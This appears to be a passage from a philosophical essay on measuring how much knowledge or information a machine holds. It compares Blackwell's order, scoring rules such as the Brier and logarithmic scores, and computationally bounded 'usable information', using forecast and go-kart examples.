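To measure how much knowledge a source contains, and not just whether it beats another source, we could average its usefulness over all goals, but we would have to choose how to weight them. Suppose a rain forecast and a wind forecast each get one point for every goal they help with, and we weight the goals equally. If the goals are staying dry and flying a kite, both forecasts score 1/2. If we add sailing, the wind forecast leads by 2/3 to 1/3. If we also add drying laundry and having a picnic, the rain forecast leads by 3/5 to 2/5. The ranking changes with the list of goals, even though the forecasts stay the same. We can't avoid this problem by counting every possible goal once, because there are infinitely many.

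*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much a signal reduces uncertainty about the state on average. Its definition doesn't mention a goal, but the source with more mutual information can still be the worse choice for someone who has one. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, discuss cases where one source provides less mutual information than another, whatever probabilities we start with, but is more useful for some decision.

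In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) replace the average with a maximum. Their *informativeness gap* is the largest advantage that one forecaster has over another in any decision. They consider only decisions in which no action's payoff varies by more than 1 between outcomes, since otherwise raising the stakes could make the gap as large as we liked. If half the patients are ill, the gap between the two medical tests is 0.2 in favor of the 90% test and zero in favor of the other.

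For the two blood cell systems, the formula gives the steady system an advantage of up to 0.12 in some decisions and the selective system an advantage of up to 0.07 in others. A doctor with a low threshold would have no reason to consider the steady system better just because 0.12 is larger. The limit on payoffs is also a choice about goals, because it caps the stakes of every decision at the same level.

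Ties of this kind may be uncommon in practice. Feng and colleagues tested four language models at forecasting the weather and the price of Bitcoin. In most comparisons, one model was at least as good as the other for every decision, to within a very small margin. This is encouraging for choosing between forecasters that answer the same questions, but it doesn't help us compare a machine that knows about rain with one that knows about wind.

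### Accuracy scores contain weights

We could instead score each machine on how close its probabilities are to the truth. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) explains why such scores aren't neutral, even though we can calculate them from probabilities and outcomes alone.

Some scores are clearly unsuitable. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. If we add up the absolute errors, giving each color a probability of 1/3 produces a total error of 4/3, while giving each color a probability of zero produces a total error of only 1. To prevent this, statisticians use one of the infinitely many *proper* scoring rules, under which people expect their best score when they report the probabilities they actually hold.

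*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) connected them with decisions. In Levinstein's example, Alice is 3 units worse off if she is caught in the rain without an umbrella than with one, and 2 units worse off if she carries it on a dry day than if she leaves it at home. She should take it if she thinks rain is more than 40% likely. This cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two losses. For this one decision, a forecast of 41% is as good as a forecast of 99%, because both lead her to take the umbrella.

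If Alice doesn't know which decisions she will face, she can average her losses over all the possible cutoffs q. If her probability for an event is x, her average loss is

L₁(x) = ∫_x^1 (1 − q) · m(q) dq if the event happens

L₀(x) = ∫_0^x q · m(q) dq if it doesn't

Here m(q) weights decisions with cutoff q by how likely she is to face them and how much is at stake. The first integral runs from x to 1 because, if the event happens, she will be unprepared in every decision whose cutoff was above her probability. By Schervish's theorem, every average of this kind is a proper scoring rule. The converse also holds, apart from some uninteresting exceptions.

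A constant weight gives the squared error, also called the Brier score. A weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which is highest for cutoffs q near 0 and 1, gives the logarithmic score, which is −ln x when an event given probability x happens. The choice between these scores can reverse the ranking of two machines. Suppose machines A and B estimate the chances of a storm and a power cut tomorrow, and both events happen.

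| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a storm | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Probability of a power cut | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Total squared loss | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 | 0.0001 + 0.9604 = 0.961 |
| Total logarithmic loss | 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77 | 0.01 + 3.91 = 3.92 |

B has the lower squared loss and A has the lower logarithmic loss because the two scores weight decisions differently. When the cutoff for preparing is between 25% and 99%, someone relying on B prepares for the storm and someone relying on A doesn't. When the cutoff is between 2% and 25%, someone relying on A prepares for the power cut and someone relying on B doesn't. These low cutoffs apply to precautions that cost little compared with the harm they prevent, such as buying a flashlight. The logarithmic score gives these decisions enough weight to put A ahead.

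Levinstein calls the Brier score the most egalitarian rule because it weights all cutoffs equally. But the logarithmic score is also egalitarian, on a different scale. At a cutoff of q, the loss from a needless precaution and the loss from being unprepared are in the ratio q to 1 − q. Giving every doubling of that ratio the same weight means weighting each cutoff by 1/(q(1 − q)), which is the logarithmic score's weight. So deciding to treat all decisions equally doesn't settle which score to use.

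Scoring a whole set of beliefs also requires weighting the subjects they cover. Levinstein points out that we are much more likely to face a decision that depends on rain than one that depends on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. A simple average would count both questions equally.

Some philosophers hold that accuracy is valuable in itself, apart from any decision, and many of them favor the Brier score. Schervish's theorem doesn't refute them, because a score can equal an average of practical losses without being about practical losses. But they still need a reason to prefer their rule to the others, and Levinstein doubts that any intuitive idea of accuracy provides one. He thinks the right rule for someone depends on the decisions they expect to face. He would distinguish carefully between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of his house burning down, since this affects what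 he would pay for insurance, but not between one in a million and one in ten million. A person can sensibly choose a score this way, but for a machine with an unknown goal, we would first have to say which decisions it expects to face, or which ones we care about.

### What a machine stores and what it can use

Blackwell's order avoids these weights, but it gives strange results when we apply it to everything a machine stores. Any map computed only from a recording counts as a garbling of that recording. So a go-kart that records all its sensor data but never uses it ranks at least as high as one that keeps only a model of the coming turn, if that model could be computed from the same data. Flint rejected shared information as a definition of knowledge for much the same reason.

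Blackwell's order also ranks a machine that is always right about whether a parcel is on the left or the right equally with one that is always wrong. Someone who knows that the second machine's reports are reversed can correct them, so both machines' reports are equally informative. But someone who takes the second machine's reports at face value will go the wrong way every time. The order compares how much reports could tell someone who knows how to interpret them, which is different from what the machine believes.

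Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, deal with the recording problem by limiting the reader. They give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the standard measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. To anyone who can't decrypt them, they are nearly useless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of available prediction methods:

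I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

- H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any method in V achieves when it predicts Y from X.
- H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without X.
- I_V(X → Y) is the improvement, which is the *usable information* that X contains about Y.

Suppose a go-kart's log has two independent marks for each turn, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The track turns left if the marks match and right if they don't. Methods that look at only one mark do no better than guessing, so they get zero bits of usable information from the log, while methods that compare the marks get one bit per turn. If the kart's computer adds a third mark that records whether the first two match, the simpler methods also get one bit per turn. The third mark adds nothing by Blackwell's standard, but computing it has created usable information for those methods.

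This separates a raw recording from a useful model, as Flint wanted. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes a similar point about machine learning, where processing a text into suitable features can make the information already in it easier to use. A commenter on Flint's post gave the example of 10,000 hours of video taken from ships, which might contain the shape of a coastline, but a navigator would have to watch it all before using it to steer.

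The amount of usable information now depends on who is reading. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". If V includes every possible method, usable information equals the standard measure, and the encrypted messages are informative again. The formula also uses logarithmic loss, so it includes that score's weights on decisions.

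For a machine, a natural choice of V is the set of methods it can run. An engineer could find out which methods these are without deciding what the machine's goals are. This choice would also explain why Flint worries less about a vacuum cleaner that has only recorded videos of people than about one with a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. But the first vacuum cleaner could send its videos to a system that can interpret them. If we are worried about what the two could do together, V should also include the other system's methods.

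### Is a broad family of goals an arbitrary choice?

A defender of averaging could reply that the average doesn't need to include every goal. We can choose a broad family of goals, publish the list and the weights, and let anyone check whether different weights would change the result. Statisticians measure inflation in a similar way. They choose a basket of goods, and different baskets give different rates, but if all prices rise, every basket shows inflation. Likewise, if one machine's information is at least as useful as another's for every goal in the family, no choice of weights can put the other machine ahead.

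*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) makes such claims easier to check by reducing the test over all decision problems to a test over a basic set of *V-shaped* scoring rules. This works because we can build the payoffs of any decision from these rules. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the test amounts to trying every cutoff between 0 and 1, as with the blood cell systems.

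A smaller family also leaves fewer pairs unranked. If we care only about goals that depend on rain, the rain forecast beats the wind forecast. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) shows when the order from a restricted family still has both of Blackwell's interpretations, usefulness and information. Roughly, if the family contains two decision problems, it must also contain the problem in which the agent can choose any option from either. A list of separate tasks may not meet this condition, and then doing better on all of them need not mean having more information.

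The reply refutes the charge that any choice of goals is arbitrary. If we want to know whether a vacuum cleaner could manipulate its owner, that question determines which goals to include. A list of household chores would be a bad choice, however long it was, because a machine with a detailed floor plan might score higher than one with a detailed model of its owner. Publishing the list makes missing goals easier to notice, but readers still have to know which goals to look for.

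The reply works less well if we want to know how much a machine knows in general. Even Flint's alien artifact might be less useful than the ordinary space rock to a geologist who wants to know where that rock formed.
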